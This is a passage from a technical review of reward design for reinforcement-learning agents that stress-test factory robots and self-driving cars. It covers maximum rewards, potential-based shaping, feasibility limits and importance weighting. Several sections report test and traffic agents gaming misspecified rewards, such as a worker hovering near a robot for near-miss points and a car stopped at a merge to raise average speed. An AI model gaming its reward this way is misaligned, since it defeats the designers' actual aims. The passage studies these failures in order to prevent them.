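To stop the loop, Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended an episode if the worker stayed in the scanner zone for a prolonged period without a collision. The loop became less of a problem but did not disappear, probably because the rule blocked one way of collecting near-miss reward but left the reward itself in place. A worker who leaves the zone before the rule ends the episode can still earn points just outside it.

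Testers could also make the crash reward larger than any total that hovering could earn. In the illustration, 600 steps at no more than 1 point each earn at most 600 points, so a crash reward of 10,000 would be large enough. Koren and colleagues relied on a similar gap in their crosswalk tests, where an episode without a collision received a penalty of at least 10,000 points. But testers have to recalculate the most that hovering can earn whenever they change the step length or episode length, and very large, rare rewards can make learning unstable.

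### Rewarding only the worst moment

Under the maximum reward, a worker who stays 1.5 m away scores 0.22 points whether this lasts for one step or 300. Attempting the 125-point crash now has a higher expected reward if it succeeds more than about 0.2% of the time (0.22/125). The threshold stays low even for very close approaches, because a near miss scores at most 1 and any collision scores at least 100.

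This works only because the near-miss score is capped well below the crash score. If the score were one divided by the distance in metres, a test in which a worker stopped 5 mm from the robot would score 200, a higher maximum reward than most crashes would receive.

Huck and colleagues found no reward hacking in the runs with the maximum reward. The average runtime for the same number of episodes also fell in every setting, by the following amounts:

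| Starting position | No scanner | 1.25 m zone | 2 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 29.2% | 18.6% | 45.4% |
| Head-on | 18.6% | 44.5% | 41.6% |
| Robot behind worker | 29.2% | 55.0% | 60.8% |

The researchers treat the shorter runtimes as confirmation that the loop had disappeared. But runtimes also fell by 19% to 29% for the robot without a scanner, which had no scanner stop to trigger. The worker may have found another way to delay that robot, or the new agent may have ended more episodes early by causing collisions. Runtime is therefore only a rough sign of reward hacking. The researchers describe the loop as frequent under the accumulated reward but do not give a count.

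The agent with the maximum reward caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the agent with the accumulated reward did so in 19. (By the paper's definition, its 27 configurations include the choice of algorithm, which would leave only nine settings for comparing two algorithms. The count probably treats the three seeds as separate comparisons.) Some of the collisions exposed real flaws, including one in which the worker reached the robot through a gap between its laser scanner fields.

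The change of reward made the search faster and more productive, but the agents hardly found more kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types, or eight for the robot without a scanner, by features such as direction, speed, and whether the scanner had triggered. In total over the nine settings, agents using the maximum reward found 62 of 78 possible types, agents using the accumulated reward found 61, and random walking found 59.

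All this evidence comes from one robot, one controller and three seeds per setting, and the researchers do not claim it holds generally. But the arithmetic carries over to other systems, because any agent that earns near-miss reward at every step faces the same choice.

### Paying for each new worst moment

The maximum reward has a cost of its own, which is that feedback on near misses arrives late. If the worker passes within half a metre of the robot after 10 seconds, the agent may learn that this was useful only when the episode ends 20 seconds later. By then it has taken 400 more actions, and it cannot easily tell which one earned the reward. (A collision ends the episode, so its reward still arrives at once.)

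Testers can get the same total with earlier feedback by paying the agent whenever it sets a new record. Let $m_k$ be the highest risk score up to step $k$, with $m_0=0$. The reward at each step is the increase in this running maximum, and the increases add up to the final maximum:

$$r_k=m_k-m_{k-1},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k=(m_1-m_0)+(m_2-m_1)+\dots+(m_n-m_{n-1})=m_n$$

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the last value remains (a telescoping sum). The table shows a worker who approaches the robot twice and then collides with it.

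| Moment | Risk score | Accumulated reward | Maximum reward | Increase in running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m away | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 m away | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 m away | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m away again | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | 125 | 125 | 125 | 124.78 |
| Total | | 125.54 | 125 | 125 |

The second approach earns nothing, because it comes no closer than the first. With discounting, the totals in the last two columns are no longer equal, because an early record counts for more than a late one. Huck and colleagues did not try this version, so its benefit for robot testing is inferred rather than measured.

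Testers who use this reward must include the running maximum in the state that the agent observes. Otherwise, two situations can look identical to the agent, with the worker 3 m away and walking towards the robot, but the next approach earns 0.17 points in one and nothing in the other, and the agent has no way to learn why. The state must also include the running maximum if the agent receives the maximum as a single reward at the end of the episode.

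### Learning methods built for maximum rewards

The running maximum also affects which action is best. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) illustrates this with an agent that has already scored 6 and must choose between two gambles. The first yields 12 or 0 and the second yields 9 or 7, each with equal probability. Only the highest score counts, so the agent keeps at least 6. The first gamble therefore averages (12 + 6)/2 = 9 and the second averages 8. If the agent had scored nothing yet, the averages would be 6 and 8, and the second gamble would be better. Similarly, a test agent that has already achieved a close near miss keeps that score if it tries a risky manoeuvre that could cause a crash but comes to nothing.

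An earlier method, from *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020), gets this example wrong. It changes the usual learning rule so that an action's value is the larger of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Because the value of what follows is an average over possible outcomes, the method averages before it takes the maximum. It therefore values the first gamble at 6 and the second at 8, and chooses the second. Veviurko and colleagues show that this rule is correct only when nothing is random. Their own rule takes the best score so far as an extra input, and they prove that it also works with randomness. This matters in testing because sensor noise and other traffic are often random.

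The practical results are encouraging, although neither group tested a robot for safety. Veviurko and colleagues trained agents to steer a ball through a maze, with rewards in some cells along the way to the goal. When these cells were far apart, agents that summed their rewards tended to settle in one of them and never reach the goal, much as the factory worker settled into near misses. Agents that learned from the maximum reward reached the goal at every spacing tested. In two tasks where a robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target, the maximum-reward version of one algorithm learned to succeed, while the standard version failed completely.

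The researchers think part of the advantage comes from how a learning algorithm estimates the value of a state. It normally adds the immediate reward to its current estimate of what follows, which keeps changing during training. At the goal, a maximum-reward agent can instead use the reward itself as the learning target. In a five-state example, this helped most when the agent rarely got to learn from reaching the goal, and a test agent similarly has few collisions to learn from.

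Penalties cannot lower a maximum, which testers may not want. Gottipati and colleagues placed an agent in a grid with gold of different values. The ordinary agent took the bottom row, where the total was 27.5 and the best single find was 6. The maximum-reward agent took the top row, where the total was 26.8 and the best find was 9. Early in training, it also went straight across squares with 8-point penalties because they did not reduce its reward. Adaptive stress testing depends on small penalties for unlikely actions that add up over an episode, and a pure maximum would discard them. Testers can sum those penalties and use the running maximum only for the danger score.

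### Potential-based shaping

A running maximum still rewards the agent for its best near miss. Testers who want near misses to earn nothing at all in the end can use *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The testers choose a function $\Phi$, the *potential*, that gives every state a number for how promising it looks. The agent keeps its original reward, for instance 125 for a crash and nothing otherwise. When it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it also receives

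$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A raw distance reward pays the agent for being close. As *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* puts the contrast, potential-based shaping pays for improvement.

If the potential is $e^{-d}$ and there is no discounting, walking from 3 m to 1.5 m earns 0.17 points and walking back loses 0.17. Any path that returns to its starting point earns zero in total. Hovering at 1.5 m for 300 moving steps, which earned 67 points under the accumulated reward, now earns none.

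With discounting, the argument needs the sum over a whole episode of $N$ steps, which Grześ (2017) derives in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent loses at each step the potential it gained at the previous one, so the intermediate terms cancel. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode starts. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping therefore adds the same total to every trajectory from that start and cannot change which one is best.

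Single steps in a loop can still bring positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so it is slightly too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that loops earn no shaping reward. For example, with a potential of minus the distance and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent earns 0.015 points for the first step that a worker stays 1.5 m away. But it earns correspondingly less later in the episode, so the total is the same as if the worker had never stayed there.

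Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that if testers know nothing about how the environment behaves, no other kind of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve that set, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.

The guarantee covers what the agent should eventually learn, but not how quickly. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, a shaped agent learns in the same way as an unshaped one whose initial value estimates equal the potential. Shaping can therefore give the agent a head start, but a poor guess about what looks promising can slow learning. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence may not hold for agents that use neural networks. For test agents, every episode before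 the first crash has the same shaped total, so shaping guides the agent only through individual steps and would not help an algorithm that judges its actions by complete episodes.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The guarantee fails if the potential is nonzero when the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with zero reward whenever $\gamma$ is greater than about 0.1.

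The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. In robot testing, this applies to collisions, to the robot reaching its destination, and to the time limit, which is easy to overlook because no event marks it. Suppose testers strengthen the guidance by using $200\,e^{-d}$ as the potential, and set it to zero for collisions but not at the time limit. Without discounting, a worker who stands 0.3 m from the robot at the last step keeps about 148 points, so this near miss again earns more than a crash, which earns 125.

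Grześ adds that a state's potential must be zero only in an episode that ends in that state. If the worker is 0.3 m from the robot halfway through another episode, the state keeps its usual potential.

This condition also separates shaping from the running maximum. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the episode's full history so far, so testers can use the running maximum as a potential. Without discounting, the agent would then receive the same reward for each new record, but would lose the total at the end of the episode. If the agent keeps these rewards, its goal is to reach the highest possible danger score, which suits testers who want to study the closest near misses of a robot that may never crash. If it loses them, its goal is whatever the original reward specifies, which suits testers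 who want only crashes.

### Choosing how to measure danger

The potential or risk score needs a measure of danger, and distance is a crude one. Two cars driving side by side at the same speed are close together but not about to collide. *Time to collision*, the time until two road users would collide if they kept their current speed and course, distinguishes such cases from imminent collisions.

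Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, compared three measures on Apollo 5.0, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulated part of San Francisco. Their test agent chose among 142 changes to the surroundings, such as adding a pedestrian who crosses the road. After each change, the simulation ran for a few seconds, and the agent received a reward for the worst value in that window. For time to collision ($\text{TTC}$), the reward was essentially

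$$r=\begin{cases}-\ln\left(\text{TTC}/7\text{ s}\right) & \text{if TTC is at most 7 seconds}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with both times first rescaled to a common range. The distance reward had the same form with a threshold of 10 m. The third reward grew with jerk, which makes for an uncomfortable ride, once it reached 5 m/s³.

The agent trained on time to collision caused a crash in 80% of 320 runs, which covered four roads and four combinations of weather and time of day. The agent trained on distance did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference between the two in any of the four conditions. In three of the conditions, both caused significantly more crashes than the agent trained on jerk, and their share of runs with a crash was 16 to 25 percentage points higher. Lu and colleagues report these gaps as effect sizes, which can be converted to percentage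 points because each run ended at its first collision.

Rewarding a quantity directly does not guarantee getting the most of it. The agent rewarded for time-to-collision produced more jerk than the agent rewarded for jerk, significantly so in three of the four conditions. Lu and colleagues suggest that it caused collisions sooner, and that the tested car's acceleration changed abruptly in the process.

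Jerk led to the most varied scenarios, but one of the two measures of variety favours longer runs. As printed, it adds up the differences between all pairs of scenarios in a run and divides by the number of scenarios. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of scenarios, so a run with twice as many scenarios scores roughly twice as high. The jerk agent took longer to cause collisions, which would have raised its score. It also did well on the other measure, the share of its actions that were distinct, which doesn't favour longer runs, so some of the extra variety seems real.

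Lu and colleagues recommend time to collision as the best of the three rewards overall, but the evidence for preferring it to distance is weak if the aim is to find crashes. They trained one model for each combination of reward and weather and ran it repeatedly, so their statistical tests do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

The comparison also doesn't settle how to reward danger once testers have measured it. Taking the worst value in each window prevents the agent from collecting reward at every instant, but rewards still add up across windows. If the scale starts at zero, a window at half the threshold earns 0.69 points and a window at 1% of the threshold earns 4.6. Seven mild near misses would therefore earn more than a single near-crash. The high crash rate suggests that this did little harm here, but a running maximum or a potential would remove the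 incentive to accumulate mild near misses.

### What shaping cannot repair

Potential-based shaping preserves the goal in the original reward, including any mistake in it. If the agent earns 125 points for every crash, regardless of who caused it, good shaping will help it learn sooner to send pedestrians out 8 m in front of a car that needs 12 m to stop. By contrast, Humeniuk and colleagues used a bonus for valid crashes, which changes the goal itself.

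The maximum reward has the same limitation. In the factory study by Huck and colleagues, the collision score depends on the worker's speed multiplied by the robot's speed. If the robot drives at full speed into a worker who is standing still, the product is zero and the collision scores 100, the lowest value a collision can get. If both move at full speed, it scores 200. Yet hitting a person who is standing still is about the clearest failure a mobile robot can have, whereas the robot may have little chance to stop when a person walks briskly into its path.

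An agent that maximises this score will first look for workers who walk fast. The researchers describe the score as a simplified heuristic, and it served their purpose of finding collisions. Testers who care more about clear faults could make the score depend only on the robot's speed, so that a collision with a standing worker at full robot speed earns the full 200 points.

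## Limiting what the test agent can do

The collision score in the factory study favoured a fast-walking worker, but the researchers capped the simulated worker's walking speed at 1.5 m/s. An action constraint like this cap leaves the reward unchanged and restricts how the agent can earn it. Constraints can be hard, making an action impossible, or soft, penalising it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, caution that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

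### Bounds on speed and acceleration

The simplest constraint is to limit the test agent's actions to a fixed range. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, tested simulated self-driving cars on a highway and gave each surrounding vehicle 33 possible actions: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². Bounds like these rule out crashes that require impossible movement, such as a car stopping instantly. But they limit each step separately, so a series of permitted steps can still cause an unavoidable crash. For example, a pedestrian moving at walking speed can step out 8 m ahead of a car that needs 12 m to stop.

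Bounds that are too tight hide failures. Suppose the tested car follows another at 30 m/s with a gap of only 20 m, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 30 + 75 = 105 m to stop. If the test agent can brake the car in front at no more than 4 m/s², that car travels 112.5 m before stopping. The tested car never hits it, so the test agent can't find the failure caused by the short gap. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², as many real cars can on a dry road, it stops in about 56 m and the tested car hits it. In their general account of adaptive stress testing, Koren and colleagues warn that restricting the other road users can remove the complexity that rare but important failures depend on.

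Agents also tend to choose values at the edge of the range they are allowed. In the factory study, the highest-reward collisions with a moving robot had the worker walking at exactly the maximum speed. An agent that favors such cases would rarely test slower speeds, so it could miss a fault that appears only when the worker walks slowly.

How finely the agent can act within the range also matters. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control a few cars in simulated traffic, with rewards that only partly matched the designers' aim. One agent, rewarded for high average speed instead of short commutes, stopped a car that was trying to merge so that highway traffic would not have to slow down. In a separate experiment, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the agent earned about the same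 training reward but did worse on the true objective.

This result comes from one traffic environment and one size of neural network, and the agents were managing traffic rather than testing a car. It suggests that a coarse set of actions may give an agent fewer ways to hack its reward, but such a set can also miss failures that depend on exact timing.

### Masks and shields

A *mask* removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Unlike a fixed range, a mask can depend on the situation. For example, it can remove a lane change when another vehicle occupies the space. Feng and colleagues' highway environment has a built-in mask, because any manoeuvre that drivers never made in the recorded data has probability zero, so the agent never tries it.

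A *shield* checks each action after the agent chooses it. In *Safe Decision Controller for Autonomous Driving Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a monitor checks every action a driving agent chooses and replaces those that violate the safety properties with actions that satisfy them. Testers could check a test agent's actions the same way. The learning algorithm should then record the action the simulator carried out, or it will attribute the replacement's results to the forbidden action.

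Some evidence suggests that agents can learn from a shield. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* describes a driving agent that trained with rule-based "safety cages", which stepped in when its decisions were unsafe. With the cages switched off after training, its minimum time gap to the car ahead in a dangerous scenario was 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 seconds for an agent that trained without them. Among agents with very small networks, the one that trained with cages drove without collisions, while the one that trained without them crashed in every test.

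Those agents were learning to drive safely, so their reward and the shield favoured the same behaviour. A test agent is rewarded for creating danger, which gives it a strong incentive to go as far as the shield allows, so it may not learn what they did. Masks and shields also block only what the testers thought to forbid, and a list of forbidden manoeuvres doesn't show whether the tested car can still avoid the danger.

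### ScenePilot's measure of a solvable situation

In *ScenePilot* (ICML 2026), Ruan, Wang and colleagues try to limit the test agent to scenarios that are physically solvable but still make the tested car crash. They call this range of scenarios the boundary band and use two signals to find it.

The first signal is a feasibility score. At each moment, the program looks at the lengthways and sideways directions separately. In each direction it compares the clearance $c$ between the vehicles with the distance $L$ they would need if both reacted instantly and braked as hard as physics allows. It also credits the car with the distance $l$ it could gain by moving out of the way. The shortfalls, as fractions of $L$, combine into

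$$\sigma = 1-\left\lVert\left(\frac{[L_i-c_i-l_i]_+}{L_i}\right)_{i=\text{lengthways, sideways}}\right\rVert_p$$

where the plus sign turns negative values into zero. A score below zero marks a situation as unsolvable. Suppose a car has 3.5 m of clearance ahead and needs 7 m, a shortfall of 0.5. If there is no shortfall sideways, the score is 0.5 and the car can still steer clear. If the sideways shortfall is 0.9, the score with $p=2$ is $1-\sqrt{0.25+0.81}\approx-0.03$, and the program treats the crash as unavoidable.

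The braking distances are a simplified version of those in RSS, without the reaction time and the cautious assumptions about braking. Ruan and colleagues dropped these because they would exclude many near-crashes that a car could physically avoid. Dropping them sets a very demanding standard for the tested car. In the earlier illustration, even the crash with the person at 8 m would count as solvable. ScenePilot may therefore still find crashes that no real driver could avoid.

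One of the formulas can err in the other direction. When a faster car with stronger brakes follows a slower one, the required gap is the larger of two distances. As printed, this always selects

$$\frac{(v_r-v_f)^2}{2(a_r-a_f)}$$

where $v$ is speed, $a$ is maximum braking, and $r$ and $f$ stand for the rear and front car. (Ruan and colleagues write that either distance can be larger, but the difference between them simplifies to minus a square.) The expression is correct only if the two cars reach the same speed before the front one stops. Take a rear car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², and a front car at 10 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s². The stopping distances are 25 m and 8.3 m, so a gap of 16.7 m is enough, but the formula requires 25 m. The score would then steer the agent away from some situations that the tested car could have handled.

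### The risk predictor and the switch

The second signal, $\phi$, estimates how close the tested car is to crashing, from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns this estimate from collisions during the search. Because collisions are rare at first, the researchers give them extra weight and add potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the vehicles get closer.

The test agent should maximise total risk while keeping the total feasibility score above a threshold $\varepsilon$:

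$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sigma_t\Big]\ge\varepsilon$$

A constraint on a total has a loophole, because many comfortable moments can offset a few impossible ones, and the impossible ones are usually those just before the crash. Ruan and colleagues therefore apply the limit at every step. The agent learns from the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. ScenePilot computes one advantage for risk and one for feasibility, and uses

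$$\tilde A_t=\begin{cases}A_t^{\sigma} & \text{if } \sigma_t<\varepsilon_t \text{ or } \sigma_{t+1}<\varepsilon_t\\ A_t^{\phi} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

While the situation is solvable, the agent learns to make it riskier. Once it becomes unsolvable, or is about to, the agent learns only to make it solvable again and gets no credit for any extra danger at that step.

The researchers call this a shield, but it doesn't block actions. The agent can still drive into an unsolvable situation during or after training, so testers need to check the finished scenarios. The objective also adds up risk over time, like the accumulated reward in the factory, so a long stretch of high risk could in principle score higher than a quick crash.

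The threshold $\varepsilon$ changes during training. If it were fixed, an agent that maximises danger would keep producing the same kind of extreme scenario at that limit.

### ScenePilot's results

Ruan and colleagues compared ScenePilot with seven other generators on SafeBench, a benchmark that runs in the driving simulator CARLA. They tested three cars trained to drive by reinforcement learning in eight types of traffic situation, with ten routes per type. On average, 89.3% of ScenePilot runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next best generator. In crossing negotiation, however, ScenePilot caused collisions in 79% of runs and ChatScene in 86%.

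These rates describe scenarios that passed a selection step, so they don't measure how often the agent succeeds on a fresh attempt. More importantly, the standard test drivers observe just four values: the distance to the next point on the route, their forward speed, their turning speed, and whether a vehicle is in front. They cannot measure the distance to that vehicle or detect one approaching from the side. Many of their crashes may be due only to this lack of information.

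A further experiment included more capable drivers. The researchers generated 100 unprotected left turns against CARLA's built-in Autopilot and replayed them with seven driving systems. They repeated this with KING, an older generator.

| Driving system | Collisions with KING | Collisions with ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV (receives simulator data directly) | 0% | 15% |
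| TransFuser (uses raw sensor data) | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent (rule-based) | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 (standard test driver) | 20% | 57% |
| SAC (standard test driver) | 60% | 79% |
| PPO (standard test driver) | 96% | 88% |

Against the first three systems, ScenePilot's rate falls to 11–16%. It still clearly beats KING on two of them, but the gap on Autopilot is two crashes in 100. Tests of a serious driving system will probably produce rates closer to these than to 89%.

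The researchers tested what each signal contributes by using it alone as a limit while the agent maximised a reward based on time to collision. They measured how much of the boundary band the scenarios covered on a grid of risk and feasibility values.

| Limit | Collisions, red-light running | Coverage | Collisions, right turn | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 37% | 0.096 | 12% | 0.183 |
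| Feasibility only | 75% | 0.084 | 74% | 0.133 |
| Both (ScenePilot) | 93% | 0.209 | 91% | 0.351 |

The feasibility limit alone produces many crashes but the narrowest coverage, because the agent stays close to the physical limit. With both signals, coverage is around 2.5 times as wide. However, the researchers tried only two types of situation, and they measured coverage with the same two signals that guided the training. Their finding that ScenePilot produces fewer physically unsolvable moments than ChatScene has the same measurement problem.

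Retraining gives better evidence that the scenarios were avoidable. The researchers pooled scenarios from all the generators on held-out routes. One standard driver crashed in 85.4% of them before extra training, in 7.2% after training on ScenePilot's scenarios from other routes, and in 13.4% after training on ChatScene's. A driver with only four inputs could therefore learn to avoid most of these crashes, and this result doesn't depend on the feasibility score.

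### FREA and a learned limit

*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar switch two years earlier, with a limit learned from data instead of braking formulas. It defined the *largest feasible region* as all the situations from which at least one way of driving would keep the tested car at least a set distance from other vehicles. A neural network learned to recognise this region from recorded trajectories of several driving programs. When the tested car is inside the region and will stay there, the test agent learns to attack. Otherwise, the agent learns to bring the car back inside.

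Ruan and colleagues object that this limit depends on the controller and mixes up what the car can do with what physics allows. The region is defined to cover any possible driver, so the objection applies to the estimate of the region, not its definition. If none of the recorded programs escaped from a situation, the network has little data from which to predict that escape is possible. The test agent may then avoid exactly the situations that all current drivers handle badly.

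Chen and colleagues compared the switch with two alternatives, no limit and a fixed penalty for pushing the tested car out of the region. The car used a driving program called Expert. The figures are averages over ten runs at simulated intersections in two towns, and the infeasible ratio measures how often the car was outside the region.

| Limit on the test agent | Collisions, Town05 | Infeasible ratio | Collisions, Town02 | Infeasible ratio |
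|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 11.3% | 34.9% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| Switched objective (FREA) | 5.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 27.2% |

The fixed penalty barely changed the infeasible ratio in Town05. An agent can accept such a penalty whenever the reward for an attack exceeds it. The switch removes this incentive by giving no reward for attacks outside the region. It reduced the infeasible ratio, but the ratio remained near 30%.

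FREA counts fewer collisions as success, whereas ScenePilot counts more. Chen and colleagues want near misses that the car can survive, and FREA does produce more of them than ordinary traffic. But a tester looking for failures cannot tell from the table whether a 5% collision rate means that the tested car drives well or that the agent has become too gentle. The researchers add that the learned region changes with the training settings, mainly because they had limited data, and that their agent often breaks traffic rules.

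### Penalties for unlikely actions

The likelihood penalty in adaptive stress testing is a softer limit. It discourages improbable behaviour when an ordinary route to failure exists, but if every route is improbable, the agent takes the least improbable one.

How unlikely a failure the test agent will accept depends on the penalty $\alpha$ for ending an episode without a failure. If the step penalties are log-probabilities and there is no distance term, a penalty of 20 means that the agent gains nothing from failures with a probability below roughly $e^{-20}$, or one in 500 million. Koren and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10,000 for a pole balanced on a cart, 100,000 for a car at a crosswalk, and infinity for aircraft collision avoidance. At such values, the agent accepts almost any failure, however unlikely. With a smaller $\alpha$, the likelihood term can rule out very unlikely failures, but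 the agent also has more incentive to stop searching before it has found a failure.

The formula for the step penalty matters as well. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian's acceleration follows a bell curve around zero, with a variance of 0.01 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. They charged the agent $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the distance from the expected action in units of normal variation. For the direction with the smaller variance, compare two ways to reach the same change in speed:

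| Pedestrian's movement | $M$ at each step | Penalty used, $\log(1+M)$ | Penalty from the bell curve, $M^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² for ten steps | 1 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 1 m/s² for one step | 10 | 2.4 | 50 |

The sudden lurch is far less likely than the gradual turn under the bell curve, but the researchers' penalty for it is smaller. The logarithm compresses the penalties for extreme actions so much that the total no longer ranks sequences by their probability under the model.

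The same formula penalizes small deviations relatively heavily. In the first scenario, a tree-search method found a collision with a penalty of 131 points, 60 of which came from tiny amounts of sensor noise spread over the episode. The deep reinforcement learning agent kept the noise close to zero, and its total penalty was 62 points.

Because the penalties add up, episode length also affects which failures the agent looks for. If an ordinary action has probability 0.8, its penalty is 0.22 points, and a failure that develops over 100 such actions has a total penalty of 22. A crash after nine ordinary actions and one with probability 0.001 has a total penalty of 8.9, so the agent prefers the crash, even though nothing in the longer sequence was unusual. That exact longer sequence is less likely than the shorter one, but thousands of slightly different sequences may lead to the same slow failure,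 and together they may be more likely than the sudden crash. Halving the simulator's time step can also change the ranking, because it doubles the number of penalties.

For continuous actions, the penalty for unlikely actions can turn into a reward. The cart example uses the logarithm of a probability density, which is positive when the density exceeds 1. A disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4, so every uneventful step would add about 1.4 to the agent's reward, and the agent could increase its total reward by delaying the failure. Testers can avoid this by measuring each action against the most likely one, so that normal behaviour has a penalty of zero. The distance $M$ has this property.

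No formula can correct a wrong model of behaviour. The simulated pedestrians do not react to the car. In the second crosswalk scenario, just walking on led to a collision, so the penalty was only 1.7 points. Real people often look up and stop, and the researchers acknowledge that a realistic model would depend on where the car is and what the pedestrian is paying attention to.

### Imitating recorded traffic

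Testers can use recordings instead of an assumed model. Feng and colleagues used recordings from two University of Michigan projects and counted how often drivers chose each of the 33 actions in each situation. Their simulated traffic normally samples its actions according to these frequencies.

To make the traffic more dangerous, the program rates every possible manoeuvre by multiplying its natural frequency by the chance that it would lead to a crash. It estimates that chance using a stand-in for the tested car. If any vehicles have a dangerous manoeuvre available, the vehicle with the highest total rating becomes the attacker for that moment. The attacker acts naturally with a probability set by the testers, and otherwise picks manoeuvres in proportion to their ratings. The other vehicles keep driving normally. In the experiments, the program adjusted fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near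 the tested car.

This blocks both impossible manoeuvres and constant aggression from all sides. It still allows reckless behaviour that real drivers show, including cut-ins after which no tested car could avoid a crash, because the aim is to measure how often the car crashes, regardless of who caused the crash. Anything the recorded drivers never did counts as impossible, and Feng and colleagues kept only recordings of daytime highway driving on dry roads at 20 to 40 m/s.

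Crashes are almost absent from such recordings. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, note that generators built on everyday driving data still tend to produce attackers that are too aggressive. They went through about 1,000 surveillance videos of real accidents, removed unavoidable collisions and unclear footage, and kept 144 scenarios. A neural network learned what unsafe behaviour looks like from these scenarios and a much larger set of ordinary driving, and the generator favours attacks that resemble it. Training against these attacks raised driving agents' success rate by 9.2% on average across seven settings. This result measures how useful the attacks are for training a car, which is related to, but different from, finding faults in a finished one. The crash trajectories are also approximate because software reconstructed them from video.

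### Importance weights

Making dangerous situations more frequent distorts the crash count. *Importance weights* correct the count by multiplying each result by its natural probability and dividing by its probability in the test.

Suppose a sudden cut-in has a probability of 0.001 in natural traffic and the test agent raises it to 0.5. Each test with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the car crashes in half of the cut-ins, 1,000 tests produce about 250 crashes. Their weighted total is 250 × 0.002 = 0.5, which gives a crash rate of 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005. This equals the natural rate, 0.001 × 0.5, but natural traffic would have needed about 2,000 tests to produce one such crash. A crash in a test without a cut-in gets a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, because the agent made such tests rarer than they are in natural traffic. When the agent changes several actions in a run, the program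 multiplies their weights.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the test agent has some chance of producing every sequence that could lead to a crash in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues guarantee this by letting the agent act naturally some of the time. To estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, they needed 87,400 tests for one simulated car and 23,200 for another. Testing in natural traffic would have taken about 500 times as many tests for the first car and 6,000 times as many for the second.

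In a later study, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a test agent to choose how likely the attack should be at each dangerous moment. They derived the reward from the aim of an accurate estimate:

$$r=\begin{cases}-W_{\pi}\,W_{b} & \text{if the run ends in a crash}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $W_\pi$ and $W_b$ are the run's importance weights under the policy being trained and under a separate, fixed policy that collects the training data. The reward penalises crashes and is zero for near misses. The agent cannot avoid the penalty by preventing crashes, because the fixed policy determines which crashes occur. It can only reduce the penalty by lowering $W_\pi$, which requires making the sequences that lead to natural crashes more likely.

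When the researchers instead let the agent collect its own training data, the number of crashes rose during training, but the resulting test underestimated the car's true crash rate. A rising crash count is therefore poor evidence that a test agent is improving.

To learn from such rare crashes, the method discards every step with no risk of a crash. In a simpler experiment, where the agent received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The agent learned to cause crashes, while an agent trained on all the data made no progress. Testers could use this method instead of rewarding near misses, if they can reliably recognise the critical moments.

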